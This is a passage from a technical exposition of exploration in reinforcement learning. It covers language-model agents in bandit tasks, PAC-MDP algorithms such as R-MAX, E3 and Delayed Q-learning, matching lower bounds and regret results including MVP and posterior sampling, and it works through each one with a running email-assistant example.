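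A running summary of the readings, the kind of help that had made the difference for GPT-4 in 2024, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models that had made too many, and two of them chose much better with it on real protein data. Karim and Keon conclude that these models kept re-testing because they had run out of new candidates worth trying. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models searching for the highest point of an unknown function. They often settled near a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget there. Simple explore-then-exploit rules beat the models on every task and at every budget.

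Language models can be more useful for drawing up the list of arms than for choosing among them. Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few promising candidates from a very large set, such as films for a viewer or titles for a scientific abstract, and then used a standard bandit algorithm to choose among them. This worked far better than using shortlists made without a language model. Its success depends on the shortlist containing a good option, because the bandit algorithm can't choose an arm outside the shortlist.

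## How PAC-MDP algorithms work

A bandit agent can try any arm at any time. In an MDP, an agent may have to take a long series of correct actions before it can try something even once, so occasional random actions are a very slow way to explore. The standard example is a chain of states. Suppose the email assistant has to book a trip through a 20-page form. Each page has two buttons, one leading to the next page and the other back to page 1. The labels don't reveal which is which, and the assistant gets a reward only after pressing the correct button on page 20.

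An assistant that clicks at random finishes the form only when it happens to make 20 correct clicks in a row. With A buttons per page and n pages, the expected number of clicks is

A(Aⁿ − 1)/(A − 1)

Suppose an agent must get through 20 web pages to make a booking. Each page has two buttons, one that leads to the next page and one that returns the agent to the first. An agent that presses buttons at random needs 2,097,150 presses on average to complete a booking, and each extra page roughly doubles that number. Adding a third button to every page, which also returns the agent to the first, raises the average to 5.2 billion. Exploiting past experience doesn't help, because no button earns any reward until the first booking goes through. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such problems keylock MDPs. The usual form of Q-learning, which takes the action with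 the best estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise, can need on the order of A^S exploratory steps to solve them, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states.

An assistant that remembers which buttons it has tried needs at most 230 clicks to complete the form. In the worst case, it clicks the wrong button once on every page. Getting to page k and clicking wrongly there takes k clicks, so these failed attempts take 210 clicks in total, and the final run takes 20. PAC-MDP algorithms also keep track of what they have tried, but they handle environments where the same button can lead to different pages, so one try is not enough to learn what a button does. With high probability, the number of bad steps they take stays below a polynomial bound.

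Random exploration fails on this form because the wrong button leads back to page 1. If it led back only one page, random clicking would take 420 clicks on average. Simple exploration rules do surprisingly well in many applications of deep reinforcement learning, and *Identifying Sufficient Conditions for Random Exploration to Yield PAC RL Algorithms* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) investigates why. For Q-learning with purely random exploration, it derives bounds that depend on structural properties of the MDP.

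### R-MAX

The best-known PAC-MDP algorithm comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*. It plans with a model of the world that is at first far too favourable, and corrects the model as data come in. In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

1. Start: give every state-action pair the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ).
2. Act: take the action with the highest value in the current state.
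3. Count: record the reward and the next state until the pair has had m visits. The pair then counts as known, and the algorithm ignores any further data about it.
4. Plan: when a pair becomes known, recompute the values with the Bellman equation. Use the observed averages and frequencies for known pairs, and keep 1/(1−γ) for all the others.

The agent explores without an explicit instruction to do so because it always takes the action that is best according to its model, and the model assigns the maximum reward forever to any unknown state-action pair. Planning also raises the value of distant states that lead to unknown pairs, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach an action it has rarely tried.

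The running example is a larger version of the email assistant. It distinguishes 100 situations and has 10 possible responses, with γ = 0.9, so no value exceeds 10. The tolerance ε is 1. Suppose an unknown pair is five steps away, across known states that give no reward. In the model, going there is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. The agent will give up a routine with a reward of 0.5 per message, worth 5 in total, to go there, but it won't give up one with a reward of 0.7, worth 7. It is right to keep the second routine, because going to the unknown pair can't be worth more than 5.9 even if the pair turns out to be perfect. R-MAX can therefore leave parts of the world permanently unexplored and still act well.

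Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-MAX for two-player games in which an opponent influences the next state. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one move. An opponent might be able to keep an R-MAX agent away from anything new, but only by keeping it among known pairs, where the model is accurate and the agent earns about as much as it planned to.

### E3

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, had already given a polynomial bound for general MDPs without resets. They first presented their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), in 1998. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two plans. The exploitation plan maximises reward within the known states and assigns zero value to all other states. The exploration plan ignores reward and maximises the chance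 of leaving the known states within T steps. The agent follows the exploitation plan if that plan's value is within ε/2 of the best possible, and the exploration plan otherwise.

At least one of the two plans, exploitation or exploration, always works. If the best policy in the real world earns less than α outside the known states, a plan confined to those states can come within α of it. If it earns at least α outside them, and no run of T steps can earn more than G, it must leave the known states with probability at least α/G. In the running example, with α = 0.5 and G = 10, the agent has either an exploitation plan within 0.5 of optimal or an exploration plan with at least a 5% chance of reaching an unknown state.

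To make this choice, the agent has to know the best possible value, which it normally doesn't. Kearns and Singh solve this by having the agent check the exploration plan first and follow it whenever its chance of success exceeds the bound. The agent therefore explores everything within reasonable reach before it exploits anything. An R-MAX agent needs only one plan, which balances the possible benefit of exploring against what the agent already earns. But an E3 agent can tell whether it is exploring, and in the discounted setting it stops and outputs a policy when it has finished, so a developer knows when learning is over.

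### Why the bad steps run out

Strehl and colleagues give one proof that covers R-MAX and several other algorithms. It uses an imaginary MDP that is identical to the real one for known pairs. When the agent takes an unknown action in the imaginary MDP, it receives that action's current estimated value and nothing more happens. The proof requires three conditions to hold at all times, with high probability:

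- Optimism: the agent's estimate of a state's value is never more than ε below the true optimal value.
- Accuracy: the estimate is never more than ε above what the agent's current policy would earn in the imaginary MDP.
- Limited discoveries: over the whole run, the agent tries unknown pairs or changes its estimates at most ζ times in all.

R-MAX is optimistic because it replaces unknown pairs with the best possible pairs, which can only raise values. It is accurate if m is large enough. Its discoveries are limited because each of the SA pairs becomes known after m visits, so ζ is at most SA·m.

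Now take any time step and look ahead H = ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) steps, far enough that later rewards add less than ε. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a discovery within those H steps. Until it does, its experience follows the same probabilities in the real MDP as in the imaginary one. A discovery can cost at most 2/(1−γ), so

real value ≥ imaginary value − ε − 2p/(1−γ)

By accuracy, the imaginary value is at least the agent's estimate minus ε. By optimism, the estimate is at least the optimal value minus ε. Putting these together,

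real value ≥ optimal value − 3ε − 2p/(1−γ)

If p is below ε(1−γ)/2, the last term is smaller than ε and the agent is within 4ε of optimal. So if the agent is further from optimal than that, p must be at least ε(1−γ)/2, and the agent has a fair chance of discovering something soon. Since it can make only ζ discoveries, it can't stay that far from optimal forever.

A stretch of H steps that begins with a bad step leads to a discovery with probability at least ε(1−γ)/2, so on average there are at most 2/(ε(1−γ)) such stretches per discovery. The proof loses a factor of four in the tolerance, so a final tolerance of 1 in the running example requires ε = 0.25. H is then about 37 steps and the minimum probability is 1/80, which allows roughly 3,000 bad steps per discovery on average. Without constants and logarithms, the general bound is 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which is 100 for the running example with ε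 = 1.

### How many visits make a pair known

The choice of m depends on how errors in the model affect the estimated values. Suppose that for every state-action pair, the estimated probabilities of the next states differ from the true ones by β in total. Since values range up to 1/(1−γ), the expected value of the next state can then be off by about β/(1−γ). These errors accumulate over the discount horizon to about β/(1−γ)². To keep the total below ε, β must be at most about ε(1−γ)², which is 0.01 in the running example.

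Estimating a whole distribution that precisely takes more data than estimating a single approval rate. The total error is small only if the agent accurately estimates the probability of landing in every set of states, and S states form 2^S sets. The number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the logarithm of the number of quantities to estimate, and the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S. Ignoring constants, m is therefore S/β², or S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), which is a million visits per pair in the running example.

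That is already much better than the original analysis. Brafman and Tennenholtz measured average reward per step instead of discounted reward, and required at least (4ST/ε)³ visits to each state-action pair, where T is the time the best policy's average reward takes to settle. With S = 100, T = 10 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1 per step, that is 64 trillion visits per pair.

The R-MAX bound is the product of the visits per pair, the number of pairs and the bad steps per discovery:

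S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) × SA × 1/(ε(1−γ)²) = S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)

For the running example, this is 10⁶ × 10³ × 10² = 10¹¹ bad steps.

Knowledge about the problem can lower the bound. If each response can lead to only a few situations, regardless of the total number S, the bound loses one factor of S and falls from 10¹¹ to 10⁹. A designer can also give the algorithm starting values below 1/(1−γ), as long as each is at least the true optimal value of its state-action pair. R-MAX then almost never tries an action whose starting value is more than ε below the value of the best action in that state. If these starting values rule out nine of the ten responses in every situation, the bound falls by another factor of ten. But if the designer underestimates the best response, the guarantee no longer holds and the agent may never try it.

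### Delayed Q-learning

R-MAX must store the estimated probability of each next state for each state-action pair, which is 100,000 numbers in the running example. In his thesis, Kakade had asked whether learning to act well must take as much experience as learning how the whole environment works. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) showed in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't have to. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, keeps only one value and a few counters per pair. It was the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee.

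Delayed Q-learning starts every value at 1/(1−γ) and always takes the action with the highest value. After each step it computes a target, r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward plus the discounted current value of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards each target immediately, so a single lucky result can change it. Delayed Q-learning waits until it has m targets for the same state-action pair, then averages them and adds a small bonus ε₁, which keeps the estimate above the true value with high probability. The result replaces the old value only if it is at least ε₁ lower.

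A batch of targets can be small because the agent uses it to estimate only one number, their average, so the batch size m contains no factor of S. The average depends on the current values of the next states, so the agent has to collect a new batch when those values change. But each change lowers a value by at least ε₁, which is of order ε(1−γ), so a value that starts at 1/(1−γ) can change only about 1/(ε(1−γ)²) times before it reaches zero. The agent also stops collecting data on a state-action pair when a full batch has produced no change and no other value has changed in the meantime. It resumes when some value changes.

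Without constants and logarithms, the two bounds for the running example break down as follows:

| | R-MAX | Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per batch | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) = 10⁶ | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) = 10⁴ |
| Batches per pair | 1 | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) = 10² |
| Pairs | SA = 10³ | SA = 10³ |
| Bad steps per discovery | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) = 10² | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) = 10² |
| Total | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) = 10¹¹ | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) = 10¹¹ |

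The totals are equal here only because S equals 1/(ε(1−γ)²). With 1,000 states instead of 100, the bound is 10¹³ for R-MAX and 10¹² for Delayed Q-learning. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance still a tenth of the maximum value, the bound is 10¹⁴ for R-MAX and 10¹⁵ for Delayed Q-learning.

Planning gives R-MAX an advantage over delayed Q-learning when the horizon is long. Suppose the agent enters a dead end where all ten actions give no reward and leave it where it is. Once R-MAX has tried each action m times, a single round of planning lowers its estimate of the dead end's value from 10 to about 0. Delayed Q-learning multiplies its estimate by roughly 0.9 with each batch of visits per action, so the estimate is still above 3 after ten batches per action. It needs further batches to lower its estimates for the states that lead to the dead end.

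Model-based algorithms can avoid the extra factor of S in the R-MAX bound. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, removed it by having R-MAX replace its estimates with new ones computed from fresh batches of data.

### Interval estimation

R-MAX makes poor use of its data. In the running example, it gives a pair with 999,999 visits the same value as a pair with none, and starts using the pair's data only after one more visit. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses each observation immediately. It extends interval estimation, a bandit method that, like UCB, picks the arm with the highest upper confidence limit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005) gave the first proof that MBIE is PAC-MDP.

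For the rewards, MBIE adds a Hoeffding margin to each average. For the transitions, it considers all distributions whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

√( 2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

after n visits. It plans with whichever of these distributions gives the highest value, which means moving as much probability as the margin allows from bad next states to good ones. Strehl and Littman call this the Pangloss assumption, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

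In the original two-state assistant example, if a relaxed user stayed relaxed after 40 of 50 drafts, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.38. MBIE can shift half of that, 0.19, in probability from one state to the other, so it plans as if a relaxed user stayed relaxed 99% of the time. After 500 drafts with the same observed frequency, that figure falls to 86%. The optimism fades gradually, whereas under R-MAX it would disappear in one step at the m-th visit.

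A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the value of each state-action pair, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that pair. The worst-case bounds for MBIE and MBIE-EB grow with S²A, like that of R-MAX, and are worse than the bound for Delayed Q-learning. But Strehl and Littman reported in 2008 that both collect far more reward than Delayed Q-learning in practice.

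### Knowing what it knows

R-MAX uses a counter to separate the state-action pairs whose estimates the agent can trust from those about which it assumes the best. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh generalised this idea in a framework called "knows what it knows" (KWIK). A KWIK learner receives questions in any order and must answer each with either a prediction within ε of the truth or "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it then sees an outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be accurate and it must say "I don't know" no more than a polynomial number of times.

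An agent can replace the counter with any KWIK learner by treating each pair for which the learner outputs "I don't know" as maximally rewarding. The escape argument then works as before, with these outputs as the discoveries. The learner can also generalise between pairs. Suppose the reward is an exact weighted sum of five measurable features with unknown weights. The learner can calculate a new pair's reward if the pair's features are a linear combination of those in earlier examples. It therefore outputs "I don't know" at most five times, whether there are 100 states or a million. Noise raises this limit, but it still depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

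Because a KWIK learner is not allowed wrong predictions, it may have to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 possible ten-bit passwords opens an account, and a learner must predict whether each password it sees will work. A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can always predict "no" and will be wrong about only one password. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times. Exploration needs the stricter standard because an agent that wrongly predicts that an action is worthless will never take it again, as can happen with Greedy after one unlucky reward.

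### What a bound of 10¹¹ can tell a designer

An assistant that handles 100 messages a day could mishandle every one for 2.7 million years without exceeding the bound of 10¹¹ bad steps, so the bound gives a user no practical guarantee. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would complete the same number of steps in 28 hours. Strehl and Littman also prove that a PAC-MDP algorithm's average loss becomes small if the run is long enough for bad steps to be a small fraction of the total. For the running example, their argument requires a run of at least 10¹² steps.

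Constants raise the required number of visits further. For Delayed Q-learning with δ = 0.05 and a final tolerance of 1, the full formula gives about 18 million visits per batch, compared with the 10,000 in the table.

However, these are worst-case bounds, and Strehl and colleagues warn that they can be too conservative in practice. Kearns and Singh call theirs "far too large to immediately claim the practical relevance" of E3, and add that they made no serious attempt to minimise them. The R-MAX proof uses pessimistic assumptions at every stage. It covers the case of an agent that has to visit all 1,000 pairs a million times each and has barely more than the minimum chance of a discovery whenever it acts badly. It also requires a model accurate enough to evaluate every possible policy, although the agent only needs to find one good one.

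The bound is more informative about what exploration can achieve at all. In the running example, discounting reduces a prize of 10 to less than the tolerance of 1 if it is more than 21 steps away, so the agent can ignore it. If the prize is exactly 21 steps away, along a chain with ten buttons per page, random clicking takes about 10²¹ steps to find it, ten billion times the R-MAX figure. Including constants would narrow that gap, but with a longer discount horizon a prize further away could still matter, and each extra page multiplies the random-clicking time by ten.

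The exponents also roughly indicate which simplifications are worth making. Halving the number of states divides the R-MAX bound by four, and doubling the tolerance divides it by eight. Halving the discount horizon, for instance by breaking a long task into shorter ones with their own rewards, divides it by 64. These ratios apply to the bound, though, and the actual learning time may change by much less.

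The bounds are a poor guide for choosing between algorithms, as MBIE's practical advantage over Delayed Q-learning shows, and for setting m. Strehl and Littman let the designer choose m directly instead of calculating it from ε and δ. With m = 10, the assistant in the running example would have a complete model after 10,000 informative visits. But it would lose the guarantee, because ten visits can easily produce an inaccurate model of a state-action pair, and R-MAX ignores every later observation that could correct it.

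## How much experience is necessary: matching upper and lower bounds

The R-MAX bound of 10¹¹ bad steps could be so high because the problem is hard, because the algorithm is inefficient, or because the proof is loose. We need a lower bound to find out. If an algorithm's upper bound grows at the same rate as the lower bound, the algorithm is minimax optimal, meaning no other algorithm can have a worst-case guarantee for that class of problems that grows more slowly. Theorists have now found matching bounds in several settings, with rates far lower than those for R-MAX.

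### Hiding one good action

The usual way to prove a lower bound is to construct many problems that look almost identical but have different best actions. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a family of problems that works like a very large bandit. One member of the family has ten actions and episodes of 30 steps. The agent begins in a waiting state and leaves at one of ten times. Two ten-way choices then take it to one of 100 states, where it picks one of ten actions. It then moves at random to a good or bad state and stays there. The good state gives a reward of 1 on each of the last 17 steps, and the bad state gives no reward.

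There are 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 combinations of moment, room and action. All but one lead to the good state with probability 50%, and the exception does so with probability 62%. The exception is worth 2 points more than any other combination, so a policy within ε = 1 of the best must use it more than half the time.

Each episode tests one combination, and the result is almost as random as a coin flip, so it provides on average only 0.028 units of evidence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) about whether that combination is the special one. Even if none of them is special, the agent doesn't know this and has to rule out nearly all of them. By the same change-of-measure argument as for bandits, it needs about 81 trials per combination on average to do this with 95% confidence, or 800,000 episodes in total.

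In general, the number of moments grows with H, the number of rooms with S and the number of actions with A. A difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in probability, so each combination takes about H²/ε² trials. Multiplying these gives the lower bound:

expected episodes ≥ H³SA · ln(1/δ) / (3456 ε²)

The constant is very cautious. For the example, which has 114 states, the formula gives 27,000 episodes instead of 800,000.

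One factor of H comes from the choice of moment, and it applies only if the same action in the same state can have different effects at different steps of an episode. If the transition probabilities don't depend on the step, H³ becomes H². Transition probabilities that stay the same across steps are probably a better model of an email user, but most of the episodic results below allow them to vary.

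The same family of problems limits regret. For a run of K episodes, one can make the special combination's advantage just too small to detect in that time. The agent then loses about H·√(HSA/K) per episode, which adds up to √(SAH³K). In very short runs it may lose nearly everything, so the lower bound on regret is of order

min( √(SAH³K), HK )

The two terms are equal after SAH episodes. In an episodic version of the running example, with S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10, that is 10,000 episodes.

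### Why one factor of the horizon disappears

In the running example, R-MAX needs a million visits to each state-action pair. An agent that estimates only the average value of the next state, as Delayed Q-learning does with each batch, needs 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) = 10,000 visits per estimate. Analyzing the variance more carefully reduces this to 1,000.

Suppose an episode has H steps and the agent has visited every state-action pair n times. Its estimate of the average value of the next state is off by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of that value, and these errors add up over the episode. Values range up to H, so if σ could be about H at every step, the total error would be about H²/√n, and reducing it to ε would take about H⁴/ε² visits to each pair.

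But σ can't be that large at every step. Suppose a coin flip on the first of ten steps decides whether the remaining nine steps all pay 1 or all pay nothing. The standard deviation at that step is 4.5, but nothing is uncertain afterwards. An episode can't contain ten such flips, because it has only ten points to give. More generally, the variances at the individual steps add up, on average, to the variance of the episode's total reward:

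σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_H² = variance of the total reward ≤ H²

If the squares of H numbers add up to H², the numbers themselves add up to at most H·√H, and they reach that maximum when they are all equal. The total error is therefore about H^(3/2)/√n instead of H²/√n, and H³/ε² visits are enough.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) illustrates the discounted version with two states. The first gives a reward of 1, and the agent stays there with a probability p greater than γ. Otherwise it moves to the second, which gives no reward and where it may remain for a very long time. An error in p changes the estimated value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much, so to estimate the value to within ε = 1 when γ = 0.9, the agent has to know p to within 0.01. Ignoring constants, Hoeffding's inequality requires 10,000 visits for this precision. But p is above 0.9, so the variance p(1−p)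 is below 0.09, and a Bernstein inequality requires fewer than 900.

### With a simulator

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) uses the variance argument to obtain the rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. The method draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, builds a model from the observed frequencies and plans in it. The guarantee covers the estimated action values, not the resulting policy. If every action value is accurate to within ε, the policy that follows them can still lose up to 2ε/(1−γ), because it can make a small mistake at every step. In the running example this loss is 20ε, which for ε near 1 exceeds the maximum possible value of 10, so the bound gives no information about the policy.

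Later proofs covered the policy itself, but at first only for small ε. In the running example, a 2013 result applied up to ε = 0.32 and a 2020 result up to 3.2. These limits matter most when data are scarce, because reaching a small ε takes many samples. In 2020, Gen Li and colleagues covered every ε up to the maximum of 10 with modified methods, one of which adds small random changes to the rewards.

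Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved in November that the unmodified method also works for every ε, with a total of

SA · 37² · ln(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples. The difficulty is that the plan and the errors in the model come from the same data. If a pair looks good by luck, the plan is more likely to use it. To separate the two, the proof sets aside the samples for one pair and fixes the value of its state at a trial number u, so that the rest of the plan no longer depends on those samples. Nobody knows the right u in advance. Earlier proofs checked a grid of possible numbers, and the size of the grid added logarithms of 1/ε or 1/(1−γ) to the bound. Zurek and Chen show that the error in the Bellman equation at that state increases with u, so it is enough to check one number below the right one and one above it.

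A lower bound of the same order comes from a problem with a hidden action. Every state gives a reward of 1 except a dead end, which gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and the bound's parameter ε set to 1, an ordinary action keeps the agent where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it to the dead end. Each state has one familiar action that raises this probability to 0.905, and a single hidden action among the others raises it to 0.91. One sample provides evidence roughly equal to the squared difference in probability divided by the variance. The hidden action's probability differs from an ordinary action's by (1−γ)²ε, and the variance is about 1−γ, so each sample provides about (1−γ)³ε² of evidence. Checking each state-action pair therefore takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples.

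This proof fills a gap in earlier work. Azar and colleagues stated a lower bound of the same order in 2012 and published a longer version in 2013, but Zurek and Chen found problems in the argument. It assumes that an estimate for one pair needs only that pair's samples, but all the pairs in its examples share an unknown parameter, so samples from one pair are informative about the others. It also treats errors at different pairs as independent once the sample counts are known, which can fail if the learner uses earlier results to decide what to sample next.

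The new lower bound avoids the second problem by covering only learners that fix all their sample counts in advance. For learners that adapt, the proven lower bound contains ln(1/δ) instead of ln(SA/δ). In the running example with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.0 instead of 9.9, so the difference matters little there.

The constants matter much more. Without constants or the logarithm, the rate for the running example is 10⁶ samples, or 1,000 per pair. Including the factor of 37² and the logarithm raises it to 1.7 × 10¹⁰, or 17 million per pair. The lower bound has small constants and doesn't cover ε = 1 at this discount factor. At ε = 0.1, where both bounds apply, the upper bound is 1.7 × 10¹² samples and the lower bound is about 11,000. Zurek and Chen have settled how the requirement grows with the size of the problem, but the proven bounds for this problem still differ by a factor of 150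 million.

For agents with no natural discount factor, one can measure the average reward per step instead. Zurek and Chen show that the number of samples needed is then of order SAD · ln(SA/δ)/ε², again when the samples are fixed in advance. The diameter D is the average time the fastest route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With D = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 per step, the bare rate is again 10⁶.

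### UCB-VI and its burn-in

An agent without a simulator can't choose which pairs to sample, so it has to plan its way to them. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can still reach the optimal rate over a long enough run. Their algorithm is called UCB-VI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step:

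1. For each state-action pair, average the estimated values of the next states, using the observed frequencies.
2. Add the reward and a bonus for uncertainty, and cap the result at H.
3. Set the state's estimated value to that of its best action, and move on to the step before.

At each step of the episode, the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. MBIE-EB is similar, but its bonus is a fixed multiple of 1/√n. The main term of UCB-VI's bonus is proportional to σ/√n, with σ estimated from the data, so the agent spends less effort on pairs where it hardly matters which state comes next.

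Working backward from the last step shows that the estimates are optimistic. After the last step, all values are zero, so the estimate is exact. If the estimates for one step are at least as high as the true values, only sampling error can make the estimates for the step before too low, and the bonus is large enough to cover that error. Regret is then roughly at most the sum of all the bonuses. Over N visits to a pair, bonuses of σ/√n add up to about 2σ√N. There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and by the variance argument the squared σ's add up to at most H²K over K episodes. The sum of the bonuses is therefore at most of order √(HSA · H²K) = √(SAH³K), the same as the lower bound. Azar and colleagues assumed that transitions don't depend on the step, which gives √(SAH²K).

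But their full bound has other terms:

Regret(K) ≤ 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL)

where L = ln(5H²SAK/δ). The middle term hardly grows with K but is enormous. With S = 100, A = 10, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above the maximum possible loss of HK for the first five trillion episodes.

An algorithm's burn-in is the number of episodes before its bound reaches the optimal rate. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the burn-in of earlier algorithms. The table shows some of these figures for transitions that can depend on the step, without constants or logarithms. The last column uses the same S, A and H as above.

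| Algorithm | Type | Burn-in in episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-Advantage | model-free | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁴³ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | model-free | SAH⁹ | 10¹² |
| UCB-VI | model-based | S³AH³ | 10¹⁰ |
| UCBMQ | model-free | SAH⁵ | 10⁸ |
| MVP, 2021 analysis | model-based | S³AH | 10⁸ |
| MVP, modified | model-based | none | – |

### How MVP removes the burn-in

The high powers of S in the model-based rows and the difficulty with simulators have the same source: the agent's value estimates depend on the same data it uses to estimate the transitions. Earlier proofs handled this dependence by bounding the error in the whole transition model, which has on the order of S² entries per action, so they worked well only with a lot of data.

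Zhang and colleagues found a way around this for a modified version of an algorithm called MVP, "monotonic value propagation". MVP is similar to UCB-VI, but it updates its model of a pair only when the number of visits has doubled. A rough record of how often the agent has visited each pair, which they call a profile, can therefore change only a limited number of times. There are few enough possible sequences of profiles for the proof to cover them all at once, and within each one the dependence is manageable. The result is a regret of order

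min( √(SAH³K), HK )

for every K from 1 upwards, up to logarithms. This is exactly the form of the lower bound. It also yields a policy within ε of optimal after about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² steps. Even a learner with a simulator needs that many samples in the worst case. An agent that has to travel to each state therefore pays no more than one that can start anywhere, as far as the rate is concerned.

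MVP has lower regret on easier problems, even when it isn't told in advance that they are easy. If the best policy's total reward per episode is v*, well below H, expected regret is of order √(SAH²Kv*). If the environment is almost deterministic, regret almost stops growing at about SAH², which is 100,000 in the example.

However, "no burn-in" is true only if one ignores logarithms. The full bound contains the factor √(ln⁵(SAHK/δ)), which is about 10,000 after a trillion episodes. In the example, even with all constants set to 1, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss until roughly the trillionth episode.

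### Two results from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Zamir, Boone and colleagues removed the logarithms from the main term in *Closing the Log Gap*. The standard bonus includes the logarithm of K at every visit so that the estimates are never too low during the run. Adding up such bonuses always leaves a factor of at least √(log K). Zamir and colleagues instead use a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate, an idea from the bandit algorithm MOSS. With smaller bonuses, some estimates fall below the true values. They trace each shortfall backwards through the planning steps and prove that the shortfalls' total contribution to the regret is also at most of order √(SAH³K).

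Their bound on expected regret is

O( √(SAH³K) + H³S²A(log K)² )

so the burn-in is back in the second term. In the example, with constants set to 1, this bound drops below the maximum loss after about five billion episodes. That is 200 times sooner than the MVP bound with its logarithms, although MVP is the algorithm with no nominal burn-in. ChatGPT helped the team to remove two of the logarithmic factors, log H and log S.

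Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to MDPs, explores without bonuses. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible MDPs, and updates it with everything it observes. Before each episode it draws one MDP at random from the updated distribution, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for the whole episode. Sticking with one sampled MDP lets the agent carry out a long plan to reach something new, which it couldn't do by choosing each action at random.

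Researchers had long conjectured that posterior sampling is minimax optimal. In September, Goo and Hong (2026) proved this for the main term, up to logarithmic factors, in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof uses the fact that the true MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution given the data so far. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the agent's expected loss is the expected difference between what its policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. That difference depends only on errors in the sampled rewards and transitions along the path the agent takes in the true MDP.

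Earlier analyses that came close to the optimal rate needed restrictions on the prior, such as independence between state-action pairs. Goo and Hong allow any prior. This matters for an agent that learns about a person, because a user who dislikes drafts in one situation probably dislikes them in similar ones, and a good prior would include that connection. However, their theorem bounds Bayesian regret, which is an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so it gives no guarantee for a particular user whose tastes are very unlikely under the prior. It also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the updated distribution, which may be hard for a complicated prior.

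### Discounted exploration and model-free learning

For one endless run with discounting, the setting of R-MAX, the theory is less complete. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimistic algorithm makes at most about

SA / (ε²(1−γ)³)

bad steps, up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can guarantee fewer. That is 10⁶ in the running example, compared with 10¹¹ for R-MAX and 10⁹ for the improved version by Szita and Szepesvári. But the upper bound assumes that each action can lead to at most two next states and that the algorithm knows which two. A single probability then describes each transition, as in their two-state example.

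Lattimore and Hutter believe that the assumption is unnecessary. They can remove it by replacing each action with a tree of two-way branches, but this adds so many artificial states that the bound gains a factor of S, which makes it 10⁸ in the example. Peter Auer's unpublished 2011 bound does not have this factor but contains (1−γ)⁴ instead of (1−γ)³, which gives 10⁷.

Episodic problems whose transitions don't depend on the step also remain partly open. UCB-VI reaches the better rate of √(SAH²K) for them, but only after its burn-in. Zamir and colleagues leave removing the logarithms in this case to future work.

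The other open question concerns model-free algorithms, which need less memory because they don't store a model. Chen and colleagues report that standard versions of Q-learning miss the optimal rate in some regimes, and that nobody knows whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones everywhere while still using less memory. In the table, the burn-ins of UCBMQ and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage contain only one factor of S, compared with three for UCB-VI, but they also contain H⁵ and H⁹ respectively, so these algorithms do best with many states and short horizons. With H = 100 instead of 10, the burn-in of UCBMQ rises from 10⁸ to 10¹³ episodes, while that of the 2021 version of MVP rises only to 10⁹. But with a million states and ten actions, a full model could need up to 10¹³ entries, compared with ten million for a table of values.

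## Problems too large to visit every state

Problems involving text can have far more than a million states. A language model writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible replies of 100 tokens. There are about 10¹²³³ possible images of 64 by 64 pixels, even if each pixel is either black or white. The matching bounds of the last section grow in proportion to the number of states, so for text or images they require more episodes than anyone could run.

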